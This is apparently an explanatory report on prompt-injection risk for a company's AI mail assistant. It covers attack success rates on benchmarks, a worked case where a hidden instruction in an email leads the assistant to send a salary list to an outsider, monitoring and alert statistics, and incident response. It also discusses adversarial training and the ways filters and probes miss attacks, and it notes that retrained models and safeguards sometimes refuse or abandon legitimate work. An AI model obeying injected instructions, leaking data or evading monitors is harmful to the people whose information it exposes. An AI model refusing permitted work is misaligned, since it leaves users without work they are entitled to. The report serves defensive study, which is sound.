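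Developers also helped to create the benchmark. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who describe the competition behind it, include staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and of the British and American government institutes that test AI. Several rivals therefore had a chance to object to an unfair design, but the benchmark is not independent of these companies.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, direct prompt injections seldom worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The mail assistant's main danger comes through outside content, so a low success rate for direct injection would be weak evidence that the assistant is safe.

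The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have recorded any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses that other tests miss, and "only known" is hard to verify. If the claim is true, other testers found no successful attacks on a model that a different set of attacks could defeat, which shows how little a success rate of zero can mean.

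### When a result expires

A success rate describes how a particular system fared against particular attacks. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 figures on 1 September 2026 and released Fable 5.2 ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The Fable 5.2 system card has its own section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz includes in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An operator that moved to Fable 5.2 in November would need results for that model and could not assume they would be better. Improvement between versions is common but uneven, as the coding results for Opus 5 show.

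A general statement of progress can't replace new figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But the attack success rate for Opus 5 ranged from under 1% to over 90% depending on the test, so an operator would still have to find the test closest to its own use.

The attack success rate can change without any change to the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, the rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. If an operator removed or weakened a filter to save money, the rate could rise while the model's name and version number stayed the same.

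New tools expose the model to new material. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the company gave its mail assistant a web browser, it could infer almost nothing about attacks through web pages from its results for email. A new system prompt can also change how often attacks succeed. An instruction to act on requests without asking for confirmation might make the assistant more useful but remove a check that had been stopping some attacks.

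A change in an assistant's permissions may make a test result obsolete even if the success rate stays the same. Suppose an injected instruction causes the assistant to send out a file in 1% of attempts, and the company then gives the assistant access to its merger plans. The rate is still 1%, but each success can now do far more harm. Conversely, if the assistant can no longer send anything outside the company, thefts by email should stop, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions as often as before.

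Attackers and tests also improve over time. In July 2026, The Decoder reported success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 after 15 attempts. By September, after Gray Swan updated the benchmark, the card for Fable 5.1 listed 4.8% and 6.5% for the same models. The September results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. They also included requests passed to older models, but this does not seem to explain the rise, because attacks on Fable 5 succeeded slightly more often when it answered directly. Most of the increase probably reflects the new attacks. A customer comparing one model's July figure with another's September figure would be using results from different tests.

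A fixed validity period of, say, six months would therefore be too long for test results on a system that changes every few weeks. The company should retest after every change, and also on a schedule, because outsiders keep finding new attacks. After a small change, it may need to rerun only the scenarios that the change affects. If the developer can replace the model without notice, the company can run a short test every day to detect sudden changes, and run the full test when it finds one.

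### What a useful test report contains

A report should allow a reader to work out which of the possible rates it gives. The company could require something like this from its testers:

| Part of the report | Example for the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| System | Replica on 12 March, with exact versions of the model, system prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards, and any model that answers in its place |
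| Attacker | Two people and a program that revised its emails after each failure, with access to the system prompt and tool records |
| Success | The fake list's phrase reaches an outside address; openings of the list counted separately |
| Attempts | 10 at each of 30 scenarios |
| Results | 3 of 300 attempts, in 2 of 30 scenarios; list opened 120 times |
| Uncertainty | A 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 2.9% per attempt, if attempts were independent |
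| Ordinary work | 200 harmless emails, of which the assistant wrongly refused 4 |
| Testers | Who employed and paid them, and who could change the report |
| Retest | After any change to the system, and by June in any case |

The raw counts matter more than the percentages because readers can use them to calculate either rate and see how little evidence there is for a small difference. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, filters appeared to make Claude Sonnet 5 slightly more vulnerable, raising the attack success rate from 0.15% to 0.20%. That is a difference of about four successes in 8,000 attempts, but someone who saw only the percentages might switch the filters off.

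Exact settings matter because even experienced testers get them wrong. Anthropic disclosed that some of Gray Swan's earlier results for models "without thinking" came from models with thinking turned on, because a default in Anthropic's service had changed. Such errors are easier to find when a report records the settings actually used, not only the intended ones.

The testers should also keep the complete logs. The framework by Lempinen and colleagues stores each test with the judge's verdicts and a summary written by a language model, so a person can check the summary against the evidence. The company should restrict access to the logs because they will contain working attacks. The directors can judge the risk from the counts, the permissions involved and the worst thing that happened, without seeing the emails that caused it.

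## Monitoring a deployed system for attacks

A test report covers attacks that testers wrote and sent at times they chose. Once the mail assistant is back in use, strangers choose the emails it receives, and the company needs a way to detect attacks among them. Security monitoring means continually collecting and examining records from a system in use to detect and investigate attacks.

Performance monitoring uses much of the same data as monitoring for attacks, but it is meant to detect other problems, such as poor summaries or slow answers. An attack can also make a system slower or less reliable, so ASD's ACSC and its partners advise operators to treat unusual performance as a possible sign of compromise. But many attacks don't affect performance. For example, the assistant could send the salary list to a stranger and still summarize the employee's morning mail well.

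Monitoring is a poor way to measure an attack success rate, but it can catch an attack that nobody thought to test. Testers know which emails are attacks because they wrote them, so they can count the successes. Someone monitoring the live assistant sees only unlabelled emails, almost all of them harmless.

### What to record

An investigator needs to be able to reconstruct a single request from beginning to end. David C suggests that operators may need to log the model's full input and output, along with its use of tools and its calls to other programs. ASD's ACSC and its partners add the information the system retrieved and any changes to identities or privileges. For the mail assistant, a sufficient record would look something like this:

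| Record | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| The employee's request and the model's full input and output | Whether the employee asked for the action |
| Retrieved emails and documents, with their origin | Which outside text reached the model |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and settings | How to reproduce the behaviour |
| Tool calls with their arguments and results, including failures | What the assistant did or tried to do |
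| The employee's identity and the permissions used | Whether the employee could have done the same without the assistant |
| Refusals | Whether someone had tried before |
| Human approvals, with what the approver saw | Whether anyone knowingly allowed the action |

The arguments are the values the model passes to a tool. Without them, the company would know that the assistant sent an email but not who it went to or what was attached. All the log entries for one request should also share a reference number, so that nobody has to match them by timestamp.

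The permissions matter because a confused deputy acts under its own trusted name, so a log that records only that name looks normal. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed scheme, listing what to record for fourteen kinds of threat. It recommends logging which user's query led to which document, flagging cases where a person with few privileges triggers an action that requires many, and storing a hash of each retrieved passage, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.

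### One email, with and without logs

One afternoon, an employee finds a message in her sent mail that she does not remember writing. It went to an outside address at 9:05 that morning and contains the salaries of three managers.

The assistant, as the company released it, keeps no record of its tool calls. An investigator can confirm from the mail server that the message was sent, but can learn little else. The employee had asked the assistant to summarise 41 new emails, any of which might have contained a hidden instruction. She might also have asked for the salaries herself, or a colleague might have used her computer. The company cannot tell whether the assistant opened other files or did the same in other mailboxes. To be safe, the company would have to treat all its documents as possibly stolen, because the assistant could search all of them.

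With logging in place, the investigator could look up the request and find these entries:

| Time | Entry | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 9:05:02 | Employee asks for a summary of new mail | She did not ask for salaries |
| 9:05:03 | Assistant retrieves 41 emails, one from an unknown sender | Outside text has reached the model |
| 9:05:09 | Assistant searches company documents for salaries | The first step unrelated to her request |
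| 9:05:10 | Assistant opens the salary list with its own company-wide permission | She could not have opened the file herself |
| 9:05:14 | Assistant sends an email to an outside address; no approval required | The data leaves |
| 9:05:17 | Assistant displays an ordinary summary | She has no reason to suspect anything |

The investigator can then search everyone's logs for the same sender and outside address. Suppose the search finds two similar emails from the previous Thursday. The assistant refused to act on one, and after reading the other it tried to send a message but got the address wrong. David C expects attackers to need practice attempts like these, and suggests that operators who respond to failed tool calls could catch an attack early. In this example, responding to the failed call would have given the company five days' warning.

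These entries show the order of events but do not prove that the email caused the theft. To check, an engineer can load the recorded versions of the model and system prompt into the replica and repeat the request many times, with and without the suspicious email. If the assistant looks for salaries only when the email is present, the email almost certainly caused the theft. But if the developer has withdrawn that version of the model since Tuesday, the engineer can no longer run this check properly.

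### What NIST found about current practice

Organisations have no agreed way to monitor deployed AI systems for attacks. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST report AI 800-4, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025. More than 200 people from companies, universities and US government agencies attended the workshops. The report divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

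Its section on security names only one barrier specific to that category, the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems themselves, which is separate from attacks by outsiders. Rao and colleagues placed most of the other difficulties in security monitoring among the problems that all six categories share, such as poor reporting of incidents and flaws, so the single entry does not mean that the rest are nearly solved.

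Some of those shared problems would affect the mail assistant directly. One participant did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security flaw. Another said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. A third wanted security monitoring standards that work across providers. Without them, a company that changes its model supplier may have to rebuild part of its monitoring. Participants also described trouble with logging when a system's parts run in different places. The report lists this as an operational problem, but it would also hinder an investigator who has the assistant's log but not the document store's.

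Security took up a larger share of the papers than of the workshop comments. Researchers may worry about attacks more than practitioners do, or the difference may reflect who came to the workshops. The report records which difficulties people raised but doesn't measure how common or serious they are. Its literature review also stopped at June 2025, the month Aim published EchoLeak, so it predates the attack on Cline and most other well-documented cases.

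### Whether monitoring finds what red teams miss

Zhang and colleagues consider red-teaming necessary but not sufficient, because it is "episodic and anticipatory". A red team works for a limited time and tries the attacks in its threat model. Some attacks depend on the details of a particular deployment and appear only while the system is running, so they think testing will always lag behind real attackers.

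The company can afford outside testers for one week a year, so the complaint that red-teaming happens only occasionally applies to it. The complaint applies less to OpenAI, whose automated attacker can search for weaknesses in the Atlas browser agent at any time.

Monitoring, like red teaming, depends on people anticipating attacks. Zhang and colleagues list warning signs for each of their fourteen threats, but somebody had to think of those signs in advance. A rule that looks for hidden commands would miss a forged invoice with the wrong account number, and so would a red team that had not thought of forged invoices.

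Monitoring has one advantage over red teaming, which is that stored records let the company look for past attacks. If it first hears about forged invoices in November, it can search its logs back to March to find out whether anyone has already sent one. A red team can establish in November that the attack works, but not whether a criminal has already used it. This is a stronger reason to keep complete logs than to buy a sophisticated detector.

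The Cline case also somewhat supports the argument. The suspected attacker's test posts ended more than two weeks before the unauthorised release, so someone watching the agent might have seen the attack coming, unless they mistook the posts for a researcher's work. But monitoring has a serious drawback compared with red-teaming, because it finds a weakness only when an attacker is already using it, perhaps after they have taken the real salary list.

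Zhang and colleagues go further and call the lack of system-level monitoring the primary barrier to trustworthy deployment. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, so they did not measure how many attacks such monitoring would catch or how many false alarms it would raise, and too many false alarms can make it unusable.

### Why most alerts are false

Zhang and colleagues treat commanding language in a tool's output as a strong sign of an attack because they assume that tools return data, not instructions. That assumption is reasonable for a weather service, but ordinary email is full of instructions. A detector that looks for commands will sometimes flag a normal request from a colleague, such as "Please forward the contract to our lawyers."

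Suppose the mail assistant handles a million requests in a year and 100 of them involve an attack. A detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests. The company then gets

100 × 95% = 95 true alerts

999,900 × 1% = 9,999 false alerts

Fewer than one alert in a hundred points to a real attack. Checking every alert at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks. The person checking them would probably start closing alerts without reading them long before finishing.

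Most of the alerts are false because attacks are rare, not because the detector is especially bad. Ordinary requests outnumber attacks by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces far more false alerts than true ones. Detecting every attack would add only five true alerts. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag no more than 95 ordinary requests, about one in 10,500.

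Combining signals can help a great deal. Suppose that a tool call fails in 60% of attacks, because attackers are still refining their method, and in 0.5% of ordinary requests. The table shows the results of several rules. Except where noted, the detector's alerts and the failed calls are independent, both among attacks and among ordinary requests.

| Rule for raising an alert | Attacks caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
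|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Detector and a failed tool call | 57 | 50 | 53% |
| The same, if 5% of the detector's false alerts also involve a failed call | 57 | 500 | 10% |
| Detector or a failed tool call | 98 | 14,949 | 0.7% |

Requiring both signals cuts the alerts to review from 10,094 to 107, but the company misses 43 attacks instead of 5. It could check the 107 on the day they arrive and still read a random sample of the rest each week.

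The result also depends on the assumption that the two signals' errors are independent. A long, badly formatted email might trigger false signals from both the detector and the document search. If that happened in only 5% of the detector's false alerts, nine in ten of the combined alerts would be false. The company can find its own figure only by measuring ordinary traffic.

A monitor can also combine signals by counting alerts per sender. If someone sends 20 harmless emails and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alert, the chance of three or more alerts is about 0.1%. A persistent attacker would therefore stand out, but so would a newsletter whose template always triggers a false alert. An attacker can also avoid the count by changing addresses. The 95% detection rate is also optimistic, because an attacker who can practise against the detector will probably get past it more than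 5% of the time.

### Responding to an alert

Someone first has to decide which alerts to deal with. Zhang and colleagues recommend ranking them by severity, because a possible attack that sent a file outside is more urgent than a probable one that the assistant refused.

The company can pause the assistant by switching off sending for one mailbox or for everyone, or by shutting down the whole assistant. Agents may act faster than people can watch them, so ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A pause may come after the first theft, so it does not replace a check that stops an action before it runs. Automatic pauses are tolerable only if false alerts are rare. If the detector alone triggered them, the assistant would pause about 28 times a day, and staff would soon demand that automatic pauses be turned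 off. After a pause, the company should copy the logs to a place the assistant cannot reach before changing anything else.

**Revoking credentials.** If the attacker may have obtained a password or access token, the company has to cancel it and issue a new one, and should then try the old one to confirm it no longer works. Cline deleted the wrong credential and either skipped or failed this check, and the attacker used the credential that remained.

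**Restoring a known good state.** ASD's ACSC and its partners advise developers to keep earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one that behaved well. For the mail assistant, this means keeping earlier versions of the system prompt, tools and search index as well as the model. Restoring only the model would not help if the malicious email were still in the inbox, because the assistant would read it again the next morning. An earlier version may have the same weakness, so the company should keep the assistant's ability to send email switched off until it has narrowed the assistant's permissions and repeated the attack on the replica.

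The company needs to tell the employee what the assistant did in her name, and tell the three managers that a stranger has their salaries. Data-protection law may require it to tell a regulator as well. It should also tell the model's developer, because other customers may be receiving the same email. Good logs let the company tell each person exactly what the assistant exposed, instead of having to warn everyone whose information appears in any company document.

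Participants in the NIST workshops asked who was responsible for resolving incidents. Several organisations may share that responsibility. For example, the mail company can revoke an account, but only the developer can change the model. The mail company should agree in advance who does what, including who may switch off the assistant at the weekend, and rehearse the procedure at least once.

### Privacy, cost and delay

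The strongest objection to full logging is that it creates a second copy of everyone's correspondence. A thief who could not reach the mailboxes might try the logs, and an administrator could read them without breaking in. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel agent whose booking succeeds while the monitoring software stores the customer's card number in readable form.

They recommend hiding sensitive fields before storage, measuring how many the software hides, and recording who opens the logs. The company could also keep only hashes of emails, but an investigator could not recover the text of a deleted email from its hash. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full text for perhaps 30 days and tool calls for a year. Removing names does not make the longer record anonymous, because the times and details of an agent's activities can help identify its user, according to research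 that Rao and colleagues cite. Staff should therefore know what the company records and what it may use the records for.

Cost is a more practical worry. ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that agents produce very large logs with much repetition, and workshop participants told NIST that organisations may avoid monitoring because of the expense. For a text-based assistant, reviewers' time will probably cost more than storage. A small company could begin by recording only tool calls, their arguments and the identifiers of retrieved emails. These records take little space and would have been enough to answer most of the questions about Tuesday's message.

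Monitoring can also slow a system down, especially if a second language model has to read every email. Zhang and colleagues propose running quick, fixed rules on everything and using a language model only for risky or ambiguous cases. Much of the analysis can also run after the assistant has answered, so the employee notices no delay, but an attack may then be detected only after the data has leaked.

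Zhang and colleagues also note that outsiders cannot rigorously audit a closed system if they see only its inputs and outputs. They want cloud providers to offer controlled access to more than this. The problem matters a great deal to independent researchers but less to the company, which wrote the software around its rented model and can therefore record every input, output and tool call. It still could not see the model's internal activity or detect every change the developer makes.

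### The monitoring duty in the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers (roughly, developers) of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. *Chapter IX*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this post-market monitoring as everything a provider does to collect and review experience of a system's use, so that it can identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The provider must work from a written plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. The duty covers much more than security, but it should include attacks, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems address vulnerability to attack by third parties.

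Article 72 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, but in practice it should require nothing of providers until December 2027 at the earliest. This is because in 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what most of the duties are. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) applies them to the obligations of high-risk providers in general.

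The European Commission has to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers of stand-alone systems three months to use it. An ordinary mail assistant would probably not count as high-risk, though it might if the company used it to sort job applications.

The most important provision for systems already in use is a grace period. A type of high-risk system that is lawfully on the EU market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Some systems that developers released without any monitoring may therefore never come under Article 72. The rule could even discourage improvements, since a provider that redesigned an old system to make it more secure might have to meet all the high-risk requirements.

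## Retraining and filtering after release

Once the company finds in its logs that a stranger used an email to obtain the salary list, it can narrow the mail assistant's permissions itself. It will probably also send the email to the model's developer and ask for a fix, as it would with any faulty program. The developer can retrain the model to resist such emails, or add a filter, which is a separate program or model that screens what enters or leaves the system. Both can help a great deal, but unlike a good software patch, they don't remove the flaw.

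### What a patch changes

Suppose a document store has a bug that lets any employee open any file. A programmer finds the line that opens files and adds a permission check before it. Colleagues can compare the old code with the new, see that nothing else has changed, and confirm that every request now passes through the check. Real repairs are often messier, and Microsoft needed more than one for EchoLeak, but engineers can usually identify the fault and the change that removed it.

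A language model's tendency to obey strangers' emails comes from the same billions of parameters that produce all its other answers, so a developer can't remove it by deleting a line of code. Adversarial training, or further training on attacks, adjusts these parameters in many small steps, each of which makes the right response to a training example slightly more probable. Because all inputs share the parameters, each step also changes how the model responds to attacks and ordinary requests that weren't in the training examples. The developer wants some of this, since the model has to resist emails it has never seen. But nobody can tell from the new parameters which other attacks the model will now resist or what else has changed.

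Retraining also makes wrong responses less likely without ruling them out. Training often works by reducing a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the right response. Raising p from 90% to 99% cuts the penalty from about 0.105 to 0.010, but it would reach zero only at 100%, which an ordinary language model never quite assigns. If software always picks the most probable token, a small probability of a wrong token has no effect until a different wording of the prompt makes that token the most probable one. In December 2025, just after sending a retrained Atlas agent to all users, OpenAI wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult.

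### How adversarial training works

The developer starts with practice tasks that combine an ordinary request, such as summarising the morning's mail, with an attacker's goal, such as forwarding a file. A red team, usually automated, looks for texts that make the current model pursue the attacker's goal, and the developer keeps those that work. It then trains the model on them, mixed with harmless tasks so that the model keeps its ordinary skills, and tests the new model on tasks and attacks that were not used in training.

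The training itself commonly takes one of two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer records what the model does when the email is clean and trains it to do the same when the attack is present. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself and earns a reward. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study from universities in Canada, China and Sweden, write a standard version of this reward as

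reward = U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if the model completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The model therefore earns a reward only by finishing the work and ignoring the attack.

But a model that ignores the attack and then stops working earns zero, the same as one that sends the salary list to a stranger, so the reward doesn't show which step went wrong. He and colleagues think this may be one reason retrained models sometimes abandon legitimate work when an email looks suspicious. Adversarial training can also teach a model to resist only a few tricks, if all the collected attacks rely on them.

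OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes adversarial training on a production model. The company trained an attacker called GPT-Red alongside defending models, so that each side had to keep improving, and then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of direct prompt injection succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement took several releases, and the attack still sometimes works.

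GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections in scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training. However, the model had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might succeed more often. OpenAI also tested for unnecessary refusals and reports that ordinary capabilities were unaffected, without giving figures.

### Whether more attacks make a safer model

A developer that wants broad coverage might collect as many successful attacks as it can. He et al. tested this approach on Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, using 560 practice tasks and two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both tools train an attacker model by reinforcement learning. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and broke 69% of the tasks at least once, while RL-Hammer found 4,282 and broke 33%.

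The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, which simulates work such as banking, travel booking and office email. Each copy faced three unfamiliar attacks: one that used fixed texts and two programs that rewrote their text up to about 250 times per task. The researchers scored each copy by its worst result. The copy trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained the same way on RL-Hammer's in 11.

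He and colleagues repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning and with Llama-3.1-8B, a model about twice the size. They also built their own system, PIPETTE, and trained models on the attacks it collected. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the most successful attack hijacked the model.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
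|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but training on the attacks it found gave the worse result in three of the four settings. He and colleagues think repetition is at least part of the reason. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it can earn rewards by reusing it on task after task. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so a rephrased attack can count as a new one. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, says that when a vendor reports testing an agent against thousands of successful attacks, buyers should ask how many were really the same attack.

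To check their explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, then reduced the descriptions to a list of recurring strategies for each tool. A language model also scored, from 0 to 1, how completely each list could explain attacks from another source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 early in the process, while PISmith's stagnated or fell. These results fit the explanation, but nobody has checked the language model's scores against human judgement. The researchers do not claim that repetition is the only cause.

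### How PIPETTE differs, and its results

PIPETTE's attack tool earns an extra reward for novelty:

extra reward = S × (1 − E)

Here S is 1 if the attack succeeds, and E measures how well strategies already on the tool's list explain it. A successful attack with an E of 0.9 earns only 0.1, while one with an E of 0.2 earns 0.8. The tool updates its list every 25 training steps, so a new strategy soon earns little. On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE collected 8,299 attacks, more than either of the other tools, and its coverage score reached about 0.6. The best collection was also the largest, so the study doesn't support collecting fewer attacks.

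PIPETTE also trains the model to check, before it acts, whether the text it has just read tries to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The method then compares how probable each token of the response would be if the model had been told to ignore the attack with how probable it would be if the model had been told to obey it. Tokens that are more probable in the first case get a higher reward. This helps the model learn which part of a response went wrong, which a single reward for the whole task cannot do.

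The next table shows the results for the complete system. The persistent attack is the stronger of the two programs that rewrite their text.

| Model | Average success of fixed attacks, before and after | Tasks hijacked by the persistent attack, of 40 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3%, then 0.5% | Not reported | 60, then 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5%, then 0.4% | 7, then 1 | 39, then 40 |
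| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7%, then 0.5% | 28, then 2 | 91, then 90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3%, then 2.2% | 37, then 4 | 49, then 48 |

The last column is important because a model can resist attacks by doing less. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed only 15 of the 97 ordinary tasks, down from 39. A customer who saw only the attack results might have thought the training had gone well. PIPETTE largely avoided this drop. Under the persistent attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed 36 of 40 user tasks after PIPETTE's training, compared with 39 before it.

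These results are impressive, but the attackers were fairly weak. A model of only 4 billion parameters wrote the persistent attacks, stopped after about 250 attempts and had no instructions for defeating PIPETTE in particular. He and colleagues also ran only one round of attack and training, which they acknowledge can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the retrained model.

### How much 40 tasks can establish

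The difference between 19 and 11 hijacked tasks comes from a small test. Both copies of Qwen3-4B faced the same 40 tasks, so the right method is a paired test, which compares their results task by task. Only the tasks on which one copy failed and the other resisted help to tell them apart. If the choice of collection made no difference, either copy would be equally likely to be the one that failed on each of those tasks.

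He and colleagues publish only the totals, so outsiders cannot run this test. But the totals do set limits on its result:

- **Greatest overlap.** If the 11 tasks were all among the 19, only eight tasks separate the copies, and all eight favour RL-Hammer's collection. Chance would produce a split this one-sided, in either direction, about 0.8% of the time (2 × 0.5⁸).
- **No overlap.** If the copies never failed on the same task, the split is 19 to 11. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 20% of the time.

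The result would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if both copies failed on at least nine of the same tasks. That is possible, since some tasks are easier to hijack than others, but the published figures do not show whether it happened.

The paired test would also apply only to these two trained copies. Training involves chance, so a second pair trained on the same collections might differ by more or less. The 40 tasks contain only 17 different attacker goals, and ten of the tasks share one goal, so they are not 40 separate situations. He and colleagues chose these tasks because fixed attacks had already worked on the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results are therefore a stress test and do not estimate how often attacks would succeed on a typical task.

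The three-of-four pattern adds little evidence. In the other three settings, the two collections differed by only one or two hijacked tasks. If each setting were a fair coin toss, PISmith's collection would do worse in at least three of four about 31% of the time. The Llama settings are also a weak test of the effect of collection size, because the tools collected similar numbers of attacks there (1,783 and 1,671).

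The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a larger collection guarantees a safer model, but it doesn't show that PISmith's collection was worse than RL-Hammer's. The evidence for PIPETTE is stronger, because the number of hijacked tasks on GPT-OSS-20B fell from 37 to 4 out of 40, far too large a drop to be due to chance.

### How filters work, and what they miss

An input filter examines text before the model uses it, and an output filter examines an answer or action before it takes effect. Each scores how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system may block the text, add a warning, ask a person to decide or pass the request to another model. Anthropic uses both kinds in its auto mode, which lets an agent take most actions without asking for approval. The input filter scans the files and web pages the agent reads and adds a warning if they seem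 to contain an attempted hijack. The output filter is a language model that checks each action before it runs.

Because a filter usually learns from examples, it can miss a new wording just as the main model can. In one of He and colleagues' comparisons, a filter called PromptGuard stopped two kinds of fixed attack on Qwen3-4B completely, but a third kind still succeeded 31% of the time. PromptGuard also discards everything in a flagged item, including what the user needs. Under attack, Qwen3-4B completed an average of 44% of user tasks with no defence and 26% with PromptGuard. If the mail assistant used such a filter, it could lose a customer's order because the email also contained a hidden instruction.

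Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as what it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, the company blocked almost all biology questions, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in outside tests, Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards interfered.

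A developer can adjust a filter without retraining the model, so a filter that wrongly blocks requests is relatively easy to correct. By the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic had changed the safeguards to wrongly block fewer requests than they did at Fable 5's launch, though they still blocked more readily than Opus 5's.

### Filters in production

The best evidence from real services is about filters against jailbreaks and other misuse by the user. It shows the drawbacks of filters and how they fail, but not how well a filter would catch a malicious email.

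*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's filters refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of real conversations and increased computation by 23.7%. Further testing revealed two types of attack that got past these filters by disguising harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response. A probe first screens conversations using the model's internal activity, so it adds almost no computation. The conversations it flags go to a new filter, which assesses the model's answer together with the request.

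Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger filter, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the progress, because the previous generation had a refusal rate of 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems on production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused less than 0.04% but needed much more compute than the final one.

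Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight target questions. The preceding design had five weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have found about 1.7 in the final system, so finding one is too little evidence that it is stronger. There is better evidence that it is more efficient, since it used about an eighth as much computing.

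Google DeepMind also uses probes in the public versions of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones, and they designed new types that worked better. They trained the probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because legitimate security work can look very similar. A probe combined with a language model that handled fewer than 10% of cases missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. But Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

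A newer result looks better but comes from an easier kind of test. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for a model from their employer, Reflection AI. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. When the researchers replayed earlier attacks on the model, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%.

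The attackers wrote those attacks before the probe was added, so they could not adapt to it. Alfano and colleagues also counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, which might be too late if an agent had already acted. The mail company could not build such a probe because it cannot see inside the model it rents. It could install a filter that reads text, or ask the developer what filters already protect the service.

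### Why every update needs a new test

Retraining a model may affect any of its behaviour, so the developer has to retest samples from across its whole range. A programmer who changes one line of code can often work out which features it might affect and retest only those. The need to retest so broadly is one reason OpenAI measures each release against its automated attacker. The developer also has to test ordinary tasks, because testing with attacks alone could miss a loss like Llama-3.1-8B's drop from 39 completed tasks to 15.

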